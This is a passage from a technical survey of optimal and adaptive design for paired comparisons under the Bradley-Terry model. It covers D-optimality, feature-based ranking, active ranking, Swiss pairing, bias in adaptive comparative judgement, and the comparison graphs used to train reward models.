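A theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960 gives a test for whether a design is D-optimal. In any connected design, the average of f_ij R_ij over the comparisons is n − 1, so the largest value can't be below n − 1. The design is D-optimal exactly when no pair's value exceeds n − 1. The D and G criteria therefore have the same best design, even though they can differ widely on other designs.

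For strengths 100, 10 and 1, the limit is 2. With half the budget on each adjacent pair, R is 24.2 for those pairs and 48.4 for A and C. Multiplying R by each pair's information gives exactly 2 for the adjacent pairs and 0.47 for A and C. No value exceeds the limit, so the design passes. These values are also rates, so moving a small share of the budget from the adjacent pairs to A and C would gain information at a rate of 0.47 and lose it at a rate of 2.

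A simple algorithm uses the same numbers. It starts from an even split and repeatedly multiplies each share Q_ij by f_ij R_ij/(n − 1). The shares still sum to 1 after each step, because the average of f_ij R_ij, weighted by the shares, is n − 1. In the example, the share for the pair A and C falls from 33.3% to 9.6%, then 2.4%, then 0.6%. Finally, the designer multiplies the shares by the total number of comparisons and rounds the results to whole numbers.

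A design that uses the fewest possible pairs is a spanning tree. The determinant of its information matrix is a single product, which is largest when every edge gets the same share of the comparisons, 1/(n − 1), however lopsided some pairs are. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) proved in *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* that such a design can be D-optimal only if the tree is a path.

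The Kiefer–Wolfowitz test explains why. Suppose B has edges to A and C in the tree, and A and C have no edge between them. The design passes only if

1/f_AB + 1/f_BC ≤ 1/f_AC.

Since 1/f grows with the gap between two scores, this can hold only if the gap between A and C is wider than the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so B must be between A and C in strength. If B had three neighbours, at least two would be both stronger or both weaker than B, which would violate this condition. So every item has at most two neighbours, one stronger and one weaker, and the path runs in order of strength.

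If every item is at least 2.89 times as strong as the next, this path is D-optimal for any number of items. Few real collections have gaps that large, since the strongest of 20 such items would be more than 500 million times as strong as the weakest. For smaller gaps, the best design usually includes more pairs, but it still favours items of similar strength.

### Items with known features

So far each item has had its own unknown score, unrelated to the others. Often the designer also knows something about the items, such as the length of an answer or the price of a phone. Suppose each item i has a list u_i of d known features, and its score is a weighted sum of them, theta_i = b'u_i, with the same unknown weights b for every item. A comparison then depends only on the difference between two feature lists, and the information matrix becomes

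M = sum over pairs of Q_ij f_ij (u_i − u_j)(u_i − u_j)'.

This is a d-by-d table, however many items there are. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each item has its own feature.

The condition for learning the scores is now that the feature differences across the compared pairs span every direction, rather than that the graph is connected. This means that no combination of features stays the same within every compared pair. It takes at least d pairs, and d well-chosen ones are enough.

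The four answers with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1 show the effect. Judges who compared only A with B and C with D could not learn how the two groups relate. Now suppose that the answers have accuracy marks of 2, 1, 0 and 0 and lengths of 100, 100, 300 and 100 words. A and B differ only in accuracy, by one mark, so their odds of 2 to 1 give accuracy a weight of 0.693. C and D differ only in length, so their even match gives length a weight of zero. A therefore scores 1.386 above C, which is correct, although the graph is still disconnected. If D had also been 300 words long, the weight of length would have stayed unknown, and so would the gap between A and C.

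The saving depends on the assumption that the listed features determine the score. If C and D shared a good quality that isn't on the list, the estimate would be wrong, but the mistake would not show up in the results from these two pairs, because two weights can always fit two results exactly. A cautious designer adds some pairs beyond the minimum, including a few between groups, to test the assumption.

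Reward models often have this form in theoretical work. Liu and colleagues describe fitting a linear reward model as logistic regression on feature differences, with the features taken from a language model. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 such features, so learning every weight would take at least 4,096 pairs, however many answers the collection holds. This count is only a rough guide for a neural reward model, which also learns the features.

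Features also change which pairs are most informative. An even match gives the most information about a pair when each item has a separate score. With a single feature, the information from a comparison is f_ij times the square of the feature difference, so a larger difference can make up for a more predictable outcome. The most informative comparison is then between items with a strength ratio of about 11, the same ratio as the ideal step between intermediate items.

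*A Graph Theoretic Approach for Preference Learning with Feature Information* (Saha and Rajkumar, 2024) proves that a feature-based Bradley-Terry model can rank n items well from far fewer than n log n random pairs, and gives a matching lower bound. An earlier version, *Ranking with Features* (2018), states the rate as α log α, where α is the number of "independent" items, whose features can be combined to produce those of every other item. If 1,000 items fall into 20 groups, and the feature lists within each group are multiples of one another, α is 20. Ignoring constants, α log α is then about 60, compared with 6,900 for n log n.

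The algorithm first writes each item's features as a weighted sum of the independent items' features. It then fits the independent items' scores to the observed log odds by least squares, and calculates the other items' scores from the fitted scores. The logarithm in α log α appears for the same reason as the one in the connectivity threshold for random pairs.

In one step of their 2018 proof, Saha and Rajkumar treat the scores as solvable whenever each independent item can have an equation of its own. This condition is too weak, because two equations can be multiples of each other and so count as one. Calculating the rank of the matrix of feature differences is a more reliable check.

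### Choosing questions for human judges

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) applies D-optimal design to the kind of data that trains reward models. Judges rank K answers to a question, which is an ordinary comparison when K is 2. The designer chooses which questions to ask, so each question gets a probability, not each pair of answers. Each question contributes the feature differences of all its pairs of answers.

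The Dope algorithm first finds the probabilities of asking each question that maximise the determinant of the sum of squared feature differences, leaving out the factor f_ij. It draws questions with these probabilities and collects the rankings. It then fits the weights by maximum likelihood and uses them to rank the answers to every question, including those it did not draw. Finding the probabilities took about 50 seconds for 800 questions.

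Mukherjee and colleagues extended the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to questions with several answers. The design that maximises the determinant also minimises the largest uncertainty across all questions. One such design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 questions, where d is the number of features. With 36 features, that is at most 666 questions, even if the full list contains millions.

Uniform sampling can fail when a feature appears in very few questions. Suppose that in 1,999 of 2,000 questions the two answers differ in the same way, and that only the last question involves a second feature. Uniform sampling selects that question once in 2,000 draws on average, while the D-optimal design selects it half the time.

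For a realistic test, the researchers took 2,000 questions from each of two public datasets, Nectar (five answers per question) and Anthropic's preference dataset (two answers per question). They turned the text into numerical vectors and compressed these at random to ten numbers for Nectar and six for Anthropic. They then multiplied each entry for the question by each entry for the answer, which gave 100 features for Nectar and 36 for Anthropic. They fitted weights to the preferences in each dataset and used them to simulate new judgements.

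| Test | Judgements used by the best rival method | Judgements Dope needed for the same ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rankings | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 1,000 | 300 |

The methods compared with Dope included uniform sampling, clustering the questions, and a greedy method that repeatedly picks the most uncertain pair. On the Anthropic data, uniform sampling did about as well as the best of the other alternatives to Dope. A threefold saving is large, but it came from simulations in which the judges followed the model exactly and the true scores were a linear function of the features Dope used. Neither condition holds for real judges. Mukherjee and colleagues leave training a reward model within a language model to future work, so the saving there is unknown.

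The slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give a formula for building a similar design one pair at a time. If v is the current variance of a pair's predicted score difference, one more comparison raises the logarithm of the determinant by log(1 + f_ij v). For an even match with v = 1, the gain is 0.22. The comparison reduces v to 0.8, so repeating it gains only 0.18. Because repeated comparisons gain less, the design shifts towards pairs that differ in new ways.

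### Designing without knowing the scores

Every f_ij depends on the scores, which the comparisons are meant to estimate, so a design that is best for one set of scores can be poor for another. If the designer puts half the budget on A–B and half on B–C because B seems to be in the middle, but B is the strongest, one of the two compared pairs is the most lopsided of the three. With strengths 10, 100 and 1 for A, B and C, this design needs more than twice as many comparisons as an even split across all three pairs to reach the same D value.

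The simplest reply is to assume equal scores, which makes every f_ij the same. When any pair may be compared, the result is an even round robin. How much this can cost depends on the largest strength ratio r between items that could be compared. One comparison gives at most 0.25 units of information and at least r/(1 + r)², so the equal-score design needs at most

(1 + r)² / (4r)

times as many comparisons as the D-optimal one. The limit is 1.6 for r = 4, 3 for r = 10 and 26 for r = 100. For a round robin of n items there is a second limit, n/2, whatever the strengths. Three items never need more than 1.5 times as many comparisons, and four never more than twice as many.

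The actual loss is often much smaller. Röttger and colleagues studied 633 cricket matches between 13 teams in the Indian Premier League, where the strongest team was about four times as strong as the weakest. An even round robin would need only 1% more matches than the D-optimal schedule, while the real schedule needed 29% more. Spreading the matches evenly would therefore have helped far more than tuning the schedule to the teams' strengths.

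An even split of comparisons becomes less efficient as the items differ more in strength. Röttger and colleagues simulated judges picking the best of three items at a time from a set of six. They drew the items' scores from a normal distribution and compared an even split over all 20 triples with the D-optimal design. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the even split had an average efficiency of 99%, and the optimal design used almost all the triples. At a standard deviation of 2, the efficiency fell to 54%, and the optimal design used about six triples.

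A second option is to put a prior on the scores and choose the Q with the highest expected log-determinant. Glickman and Jensen's *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* takes this Bayesian approach to tournament schedules, where past results provide a natural prior. Suppose the designer knows that items A, B and C have strengths 100, 10 and 1 in some order, and gives B a 60% chance of being the middle one and A and C 20% each. The best design then assigns about 40% of the comparisons to each pair involving B and 20% to the pair A and C. If the designer is 90% sure about B, the share for A and C drops to about 1%. The quality of the design depends on the quality of the prior, and an overconfident prior nearly eliminates the comparisons that could correct it.

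The third approach is to design for the worst case. Maximising the smallest possible determinant doesn't work if the strengths can be arbitrarily unequal, because the determinant can then come arbitrarily close to zero under every design. In the preprint of *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model*, Graßhoff and Schwabe instead propose maximin efficient designs. A design's efficiency is measured relative to the best design for a given set of scores, and a maximin efficient design makes the lowest efficiency across all sets of scores as high as possible. If any item could turn out to be the strongest, relabelling the items doesn't change the problem, so by symmetry an even round robin is maximin efficient. It is also the design chosen by assuming equal scores.

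Dope's design is also exactly the design for equal scores. Mukherjee and colleagues call it a worst-case design because they replace the terms that depend on the scores with a lower bound. This bound is the same for every question, so it does not affect which design is best.

An alternative is to estimate the weights first and then design for the estimate. In a simulation with 36 features and 500 comparisons, Dope's largest prediction error was 15.8. Switching to a design based on estimated weights gave an error of 100.4 when the switch came after 100 comparisons and 19.8 when it came after 400. A design based on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, gave 9.2. Knowing the weights would have cut Dope's error by about 40%, but designing for an estimate increased it, especially when the estimate came from only 100 comparisons. Ranking errors differed less, at 0.107 for Dope, 0.142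 and 0.104 for switching after 100 and 400 comparisons, and 0.092 with the true weights. Each test changed the design only once, so the results don't show whether updating it repeatedly as answers arrive would help.

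## Does it pay to choose pairs in the light of earlier answers?

Mukherjee and colleagues changed their design only once, but a designer can revise the choice of pairs after every answer or batch of answers. Revising this often can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to pick out the best few items, sometimes by many times. The reduction is usually much smaller when the aim is an accurate score for every item, and choosing pairs this way can bias those scores.

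### Sorting with and without errors

If judges never make mistakes, putting items in order is the sorting problem of computer science. There are n! possible orders, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain, so no method can guarantee the right order in fewer than log2(n!) comparisons. For large n this is about n log2 n. Binary insertion adds items one at a time, comparing each new item with the middle of the ordered list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. For 1,000 items it needs at most 8,977 comparisons, which is close to the lower limit of 8,530.

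Random pairs do far worse at this task. Only a direct comparison can settle the order of two neighbours in the ranking, because every other item either beats both or loses to both. The random draw must therefore include all 999 neighbouring pairs. To have a 50% chance of including them all, a designer has to draw all but about 350 of the 499,500 pairs.

Knowing how the items relate to one another can save much more. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, place the items at known points in a d-dimensional space and assume that a judge prefers whichever item is closer to an unknown ideal point. Each answer shows which side of a boundary the ideal point is on. Their algorithm adds items in random order and asks about a pair only if earlier answers do not already imply the result. Once k items are in order, the chance that it must ask about a given pair falls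 like d/k². Each new item therefore needs about d/k questions, so ranking n items takes on the order of d log n questions. A designer who picks pairs at random still has to ask about nearly every pair, even when the positions are known.

Sorting needs more comparisons when some answers are wrong, but it keeps much of its advantage. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out exactly how many comparisons it takes to sort n items, for large n, when every answer is wrong with the same probability. The number is about 2.3 n log2 n if 10% of answers are wrong, 15 n log2 n if a third are wrong, and 43 n log2 n if 40% are wrong.

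Repeating a question and taking the majority answer doesn't correct an error if the judge gives the same wrong answer every time. For such judges, Jamieson and Nowak instead compare each of the two items with third items that may lie between them. They tested this on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds are, using a two-dimensional map of the sounds. The algorithm used judgements on 14.5% of the pairs, and its results differed from the human judgements on 31% of all pairs. The map, which they had built from the full data, differed on 23%.

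### What active ranking saves

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate is not the same for every pair. It approaches one half as two items become equal, so most of the cost comes from items that are hard to tell apart. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, give an algorithm that concentrates on these items. To find the best k items, it works in rounds:

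1. It compares every undecided item with an opponent drawn at random from all the other items.
2. It updates each undecided item's share of wins, which estimates the probability of beating a random opponent.
3. It stops testing an item once a confidence interval places that item clearly inside or outside the top k.

The algorithm chooses which items to test but leaves their opponents to chance. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons it needs is

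sum over items of 1 / gap_i²,

where gap_i is the difference in average win probability between item i and the nearest item on the other side of the cut-off. A fixed random design needs about n divided by the square of the smallest gap, because it tests every item as thoroughly as the hardest one.

Suppose 100 items have average win probabilities spaced 0.005 apart, from about 0.25 to 0.75, and the aim is to find the top ten. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the fixed design needs 4 million comparisons and the adaptive one about 127,000, or 31 times fewer. This ratio can grow in proportion to the number of items. But adaptive choice saves nothing if the top ten are all equal and the other 90 are all equal, because every gap is then the same. It also saves nothing when the aim is a complete ranking of evenly spaced items, because every item is equally close to its neighbours.

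Heckel and colleagues do not assume the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that if no win probability is close to 0 or 1, assuming it would reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. The model can help more when outcomes are nearly certain. In the extreme case where the better item always wins, a sorting algorithm finds the best of n items in about n log n comparisons, while their algorithm needs about n² log n.

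They also tested two algorithms that rely on the model, using ten items. These used fewer comparisons than the researchers' own method when some outcomes were almost certain, and more otherwise. When the researchers replaced some of the win probabilities with random numbers, the two algorithms often returned the wrong item, while the researchers' method still succeeded.

The theoretical savings do not always appear in practice. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compares active ranking with simply counting wins on two datasets, using 8 to 256 comparisons. The two methods were almost equally accurate, because the confidence intervals were so conservative that many pairs remained undecided. However, the test measured error in estimated win rates, whereas active ranking is designed to get the order right.

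### Rules for picking the next pair

The simplest rule for choosing individual pairs is uncertainty sampling. After each answer, a program refits the scores, calculates the win probability for every candidate pair, and selects the pair closest to 50–50. That pair has the highest Fisher information, but the rule does not account for how much the designer already knows about it, so two items that have split 1,000 comparisons evenly rank as high as two items that nobody has tested.

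Expected information gain corrects this. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes the calculation. The program draws many plausible sets of scores from the current posterior distribution and computes the win probability under each. It then takes the entropy of the average prediction, which measures the total uncertainty about the answer in bits. From this it subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is the uncertainty due to the judge's randomness. The difference is how much the answer is expected to reveal about the scores.

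| Pair | Win probability under the sampled scores | Average prediction | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-measured tie | 0.5 in all | 0.5 | 0 |
| Untested pair | 0.9 in half, 0.1 in half | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Partly tested pair | 0.9 in half, 0.5 in half | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Well-measured mismatch | 0.9 in all | 0.9 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the first two pairs equally and the third below them. Expected information gain puts the untested pair first and gives almost no weight to the well-measured tie. When the scores are already fairly accurate, the expected gain, in natural-log units, is about half of log(1 + f_ij v), where v is the current variance of the score difference. The rule then picks nearly the same pairs as a D-optimal design updated with the latest estimates.

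Sampling plausible sets of scores is the difficult step for a neural reward model. A common shortcut is to train several networks separately and ask about the pair on which their predictions differ most. Zhou and Biyik instead track the uncertainty in a few directions in the network's parameter space. On simulated control tasks, their method learned from preferences at least as efficiently as the alternatives they tested and ran much faster.

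Swiss pairing, which comes from chess tournaments, needs no fitted model. It pairs items at random in the first round, and in each later round it pairs every item with another that has the same or nearly the same number of wins. All the comparisons in a round can be made in parallel.

Another method that needs little computation is to run a sorting algorithm repeatedly. Quicksort picks one item at random, compares all the others with it, divides them into winners and losers, and repeats the process within each group. In *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) found that repeated sorting performed much better than random pairs and as well as the best adaptive methods of the time, with a tiny fraction of their computation.

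If the aim is to score every item, closer matches help more when the scores are more spread out. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Random pairs then give an average information of 0.18 per comparison, while perfectly even matches give 0.25, about 40% more. With a standard deviation of 2, random pairs give 0.12, so even matches roughly double the information. The improvement is larger for the strongest and weakest items, which random pairs measure poorly. But even matches connect items with very different scores through long chains of comparisons, and errors accumulate along these chains.

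### Leaving decided pairs alone

Many users of a reward model need to know which of two answers is better, but not by exactly how much. Zhao and Jun (2026) build their method around this goal in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They start with a pool of answer pairs and use the linear model from the previous section. The score difference for a pair is b'x, where x is the difference between the two answers' features and b is the list of unknown weights. They call the size of the score difference the margin.

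Suppose the estimated score difference for one pair is 3, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.5, and for another it is 0.2, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.7. G-optimal design would prioritize the first pair because its interval is wider. But the first answer in that pair is almost certainly better, so narrowing the interval would not change which answer is judged better, while the order of the second pair is still uncertain.

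Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty about each pair by its margin. If M is the information matrix, their ideal design chooses the sampling distribution Q that minimises the largest value, over all pairs in the pool, of

√(x' M⁻¹ x) / |b'x|.

The square of the smallest achievable value, written ρ*, is roughly the number of labels needed to bring the hardest pair's standard error down to its margin. A label is one judge's answer about one pair.

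The ideal design depends on the unknown weights, so the algorithm approaches it in stages. It collects a first set of labels with a G-optimal design and estimates the weights. In each later round, it marks pairs as decided if their estimated margin exceeds a threshold, computes a new design for the undecided pairs, collects labels and halves the threshold. It may still collect labels for a decided pair if they would help to settle an undecided one. Once every pair is decided, it repeats every comparison it selected and fits the final model to the new labels only.

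With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the user permits, the final model picks the better answer in every pair of the pool. The number of labels is at most a constant times ρ* times logarithmic factors, plus the cost of the first stage and some smaller terms. Zhao and Jun also prove that any method with the same reliability needs, on average, at least

8 κ ρ* ln(1/(2.4 δ))

labels, where κ is the Fisher information for the most lopsided pair in the pool. The main term in their guarantee is therefore close to the best possible unless some pairs are very lopsided.

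The other terms can be very large. With 15 features, 100 pairs, margins of at most 1 and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the formula for the first stage alone gives more than six million labels. In a simulation of about this size, Zhao and Jun used a practical version with 75 labels in the first stage and no final repetition. Judged by estimated confidence intervals, it had settled more pairs than five other methods after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest. It used most of its labels on 40 difficult pairs that all depended on nearly the same combination of features, so its labels gave little information about other combinations.

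For real preferences they used a simpler, greedy rule, which asks about the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated score difference|.

This value is positive only if the interval includes zero. The greedy rule is not covered by the guarantee, since it fits the final model to the same answers that guided its choices. But Zhao and Jun prove that it needs far fewer labels in one simple case, where d − 1 of d unrelated pairs have a margin of 1 and the other has a small margin ε. A rule that always asks about the widest interval needs about d/ε² labels, because it asks about all pairs nearly equally often, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². For 20 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 labels versus 120, ignoring constants and logarithms.

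Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless preference dataset, training a linear reward model on features from Gemma 2, a small language model. They averaged results over 50 runs with different splits of the data. The greedy rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than all five alternatives, including D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well at first but later improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun attribute D-optimal design's early lead to its focus on wide intervals and its later stagnation to its failure to use the answers. However, their formula for D-optimal design does weight each pair by its current estimated information.

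In a second test, each reward model chose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The greedy rule beat every alternative at all three labelling budgets with both judges. Its lead over D-optimal design was relatively small, and some confidence intervals in the comparison included zero. The benefit of adaptive choice on real preferences is therefore consistent, but far smaller than in the example with one close pair.

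### A Swiss tournament on a small budget

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, report much larger savings, but only in simulation. They drew true scores for 100 items from a normal distribution, simulated comparisons with some ties, and measured the correlation between estimated and true scores. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, starts with random pairs and then prioritizes pairs with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the estimated win probability. Despite the name, this is the near-tie rule, because p(1 − p) does not depend on how uncertain the scores are.

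| Method | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, Bradley-Terry scores | about 550 | Worse than both Swiss methods |
| Plain Swiss tournament | 450–550 | Better than random pairs with Bradley-Terry scores |
| Full round robin, wins counted | 4,950 | Correlation of about 0.96 |
| Swiss InfoGain | about 550 or just under 2,500 | Higher correlation than one round robin |

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos give two different budgets for Swiss InfoGain. In their first experiment, they say it beat the round robin with a ninth of the data, which would be about 550 comparisons. In the second, which averages 100 simulations, they say it needs just under 2,500. They report that repeated round robins needed more than 15,000 comparisons to clearly overtake it, and random pairs with Bradley-Terry scores needed more than 17,500. The savings they calculate from these figures, 83% and 86%, match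 a budget of 2,500. Swiss InfoGain therefore probably used about half as much data as the round robin in the first experiment, rather than a ninth.

The Bradley-Terry baseline was also weak because the program took only 20 small steps towards the maximum-likelihood estimate. By a rough calculation, these steps cover less than half the distance with 550 comparisons, so the scores do not fully account for the strength of each item's opponents. The results support Swiss pairing when few comparisons can be made, but they probably overstate how many comparisons it saves over random pairing with properly fitted scores.

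The researchers also tried Quicksort and got much poorer results than Maystre and Grossglauser had. One likely reason is that the researchers scored items by counting wins, which gives equal credit for every win even though items in Quicksort face opponents of very different strength.

### How adaptive choice biases scores

Suppose judges compare two equally good items ten times, and the designer stops if either item wins at least eight. This happens by chance 11% of the time, and the designer then records odds of at least 4 to 1 without collecting the comparisons that would correct them. If the result is closer, the designer continues, and further answers bring the estimate towards the truth. Because only the closer results are corrected, the items appear further apart on average than they are.

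Choosing pairs adaptively does not change which scores maximise the likelihood, as long as each choice depends only on earlier answers, because each choice then contributes a factor that does not involve the scores. It does change how the estimates vary from one repetition of the study to another, so standard errors and confidence bounds derived for a fixed set of pairs may be wrong. Zhao and Jun's algorithm therefore repeats its questions before fitting the final model. This roughly doubles the number of labels in the later rounds, and it works only if the second answers are independent of the first.

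Schools and examination boards have met this problem in comparative judgement, where teachers or examiners compare pairs of essays instead of marking each one. The adaptive version pairs essays of similar quality. Its advocates reported very high reliability, meaning the share of variation in estimated scores that reflects real differences in quality. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability estimate above 0.8 even when judgements are random.

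This can happen with Swiss pairing. If all essays are equally good, an essay that wins its first comparison by luck next meets another lucky winner. If it wins again, the model places it above an essay that already appears better than average. Each round spreads the scores further, although the essays don't differ in quality. The usual formula for reliability counts this extra spread as real differences between essays.

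Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real English essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 in the adaptive study but 0.82 when judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays, so error accounted for 18% of the variation rather than 3%. A separate non-adaptive study had a reliability of only 0.70, but its scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. The higher reported reliability therefore did not mean that the adaptive scores were more valid.

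Penalties can remove much of the bias, but the choice of penalty matters. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, simulated 1,000 comparisons among 100 items whose scores had a standard deviation of 2, using random or Swiss pairing. They ran 1,000 simulations for each pairing method under each of three score distributions. All four penalties they tested greatly reduced the bias with random pairs, but only one did so with Swiss pairing.

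The most common penalty in comparative judgement depends on an item's observed share of wins. Swiss pairing gives strong items strong opponents, so their share of wins stays near one half and the penalty almost disappears. The penalty that worked depends on an item's estimated chances of beating each of the other items. Suppose a strong item wins 12 of its 20 comparisons but would beat the average opponent 90% of the time. With the simulation's settings, the common penalty removes 0.06 of a win and the better one removes 0.24. Hamilton and Tawn also propose a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias by simulation and subtracts it. They find that this removes most of the bias.

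They still regard adaptive pairing as more efficient, but distrust of the reliability figures has limited its use. Digital Assess, which offers adaptive comparative judgement, made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, which runs the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. A designer who wants both adaptive pairs and a trustworthy measure of accuracy can reserve some comparisons for randomly chosen pairs and use them only to test the scores.

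### A guarantee for comparisons added later

Yang and Ma's bound on the largest error for fixed designs also holds for some adaptively chosen data, whether the scores are estimated by maximum likelihood or Rank Centrality. In their setting, judges first complete a fixed set of comparisons. Someone who has seen the outcomes, and may know the true scores, then decides how many more times to compare each pair. Judges supply new, independent answers, and the analyst fits all the data together without knowing which comparisons came first. Λ in the bound, the algebraic connectivity weighted by comparison counts, is calculated from the final graph.

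The proof first bounds the random error in the initial answers, whose pairs did not depend on any outcome. It then treats the initial answers and the added pairs as given, which makes the new answers independent, and bounds their error separately. The bound holds even if the extra pairs are chosen maliciously, so letting pairs depend on earlier outcomes does not by itself make the estimates unreliable.

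However, the theorem covers only one added batch. In a Swiss tournament or under a greedy rule, the choices in every later round also depend on answers from comparisons added in earlier rounds. The first batch alone must also meet the minimum connectivity that the fixed-design bound requires. For 100 items with a dynamic range of 10, this takes at least 23,000 comparisons even if the constant is 1, which is 23 times the whole budget in Hamilton and Tawn's simulations.

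The theorem limits the largest error but does not show that the scores are unbiased or that the usual standard errors are correct, so it is compatible with the inflated reliability in the essay studies. It also does not show that adaptive choice is better than a fixed design with the same Λ. Yang and Ma leave the design of useful adaptive strategies to future work.

### Waiting for answers

A fully sequential method must wait for each answer before choosing the next pair. At one minute per answer, sorting 1,000 items by binary insertion takes about six days without a break. Quicksort makes more comparisons but can send out all those that share a pivot at once, so it finishes in a few dozen rounds. A fixed design needs only one round, and people can prepare all the questions in advance.

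Choosing pairs in batches is a compromise between updating after every label and choosing all the pairs in advance. Updating after every label is often impractical, so Zhao and Jun collected 50 labels at a time in their tests on real preferences. A Swiss tournament among 100 items also makes 50 comparisons per round, so 1,000 comparisons take 20 rounds. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tested a schedule that makes the first half of the comparisons on random pairs and then switches to Swiss pairing. This reduces the waiting between rounds because random pairs don't depend on earlier answers, but at small budgets it did worse than using Swiss pairing throughout.

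Choosing the 50 highest-ranked pairs as a batch can waste labels, because those pairs may all address the same uncertainty. Suppose 50 evenly matched pairs have identical feature differences and the predicted score difference has a variance of 1. Labelling all 50 raises the logarithm of the determinant by only 2.6, whereas their separate gains add up to 11.2.

The program can avoid this by choosing the pairs in a batch one at a time and updating the variances after each choice. It doesn't need the answers for this step, because the approximate reduction in variance depends only on the pair's features and its current estimated win probability. It can't update the estimated scores until it has the answers, so with a larger batch it has to use older estimates.

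## What does the comparison graph look like in reward-model training?

Most reward models learn from a disconnected comparison graph, made up mostly of isolated pairs. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and usually neither answer appears in another comparison. If each answer is an item, 10,000 prompts give 20,000 items and 10,000 edges, and each edge is a separate component. Connecting all the items would take at least 19,999 edges. Each edge also has only one comparison, so if every answer had a separate score, all the maximum-likelihood estimates would be infinite. Datasets with several answers per prompt, such as Nectar, have larger components, but the answers to different prompts are still not connected.

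Rankings of AI models are based on much better data than reward models are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites 1.7 million votes among 130 models on LMArena, or more than 26,000 per model. Reward modeling is also harder, because the model must score answers that nobody has compared with any others.

### What joins the prompts

A reward model can learn from this graph because it computes every score with the same function of the text. As Liu and colleagues describe, developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. Every comparison then adjusts the same parameters. If judges prefer the more accurate answer to a question about tax, the reward model may also score accurate answers to medical questions more highly, although no edge connects the tax answers to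 the medical ones. When scores are linear in the features, the compared pairs together only have to differ in every relevant direction, as explained earlier.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn score differences from such data. They assume that the true score is a smooth function of an embedding, the list of numbers with which a language model represents a text, and that judges seldom compare very unequal answers. The prediction error then vanishes as the number of comparisons m grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound shrinks like

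m^(−a / (a + d)),

where d is the length of the embedding and a grows with the smoothness of the score. For a = 4 and d = 10, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons. For d = 4,096, a typical length for a language model, it takes 2^1025 times as many. The theorem therefore shows that learning is possible in principle but can't explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons. A likelier reason is that pretraining has already done most of the work. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, conjecture that the true score is already close to a linear function of the embedding.

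### The offset of each prompt

Write theta(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. If judges compare only answers to the same prompt, replacing the scores with

theta(x, y) + c(x)

changes none of the win probabilities, whatever the function c. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition. Suppose the answers to one prompt score 3 and 1, and the answers to another score 0.5 and −1.5. The better answer wins with probability 0.88 in both cases. Adding 10 to both scores for the second prompt leaves that probability at 0.88, but now its worse answer outscores everything written for the first prompt.

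The shared function doesn't remove this freedom. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic or language, has the same value for both answers and cancels, so the data contain no information about its weight. Features that vary between answers let a reward model compare across prompts, but only by assumption. If judges prefer accurate answers within each prompt, a linear model will score an accurate answer to one prompt above an inaccurate answer to another. If people found every answer to the second prompt more useful, no same-prompt comparison would show it.

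Training still gives every prompt some offset, which depends on the starting parameters, the order of training and any penalty. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero. This penalty raised accuracy on the complex tasks in RM-Bench, a test for reward models, by more than 5%. Training language models with the resulting rewards made their answers 40% shorter and improved their results on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answer quality, by 7%. Like the ridge penalty, this one adds no evidence about which prompts have the better answers.

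For many purposes the offset is harmless. A program that generates 16 answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score makes the same choice for any c(x). Reinforcement learning is also unaffected in principle. Developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, where a policy is a language model seen as a rule for choosing answers and the reference is the model before this training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use the known solution to this problem:

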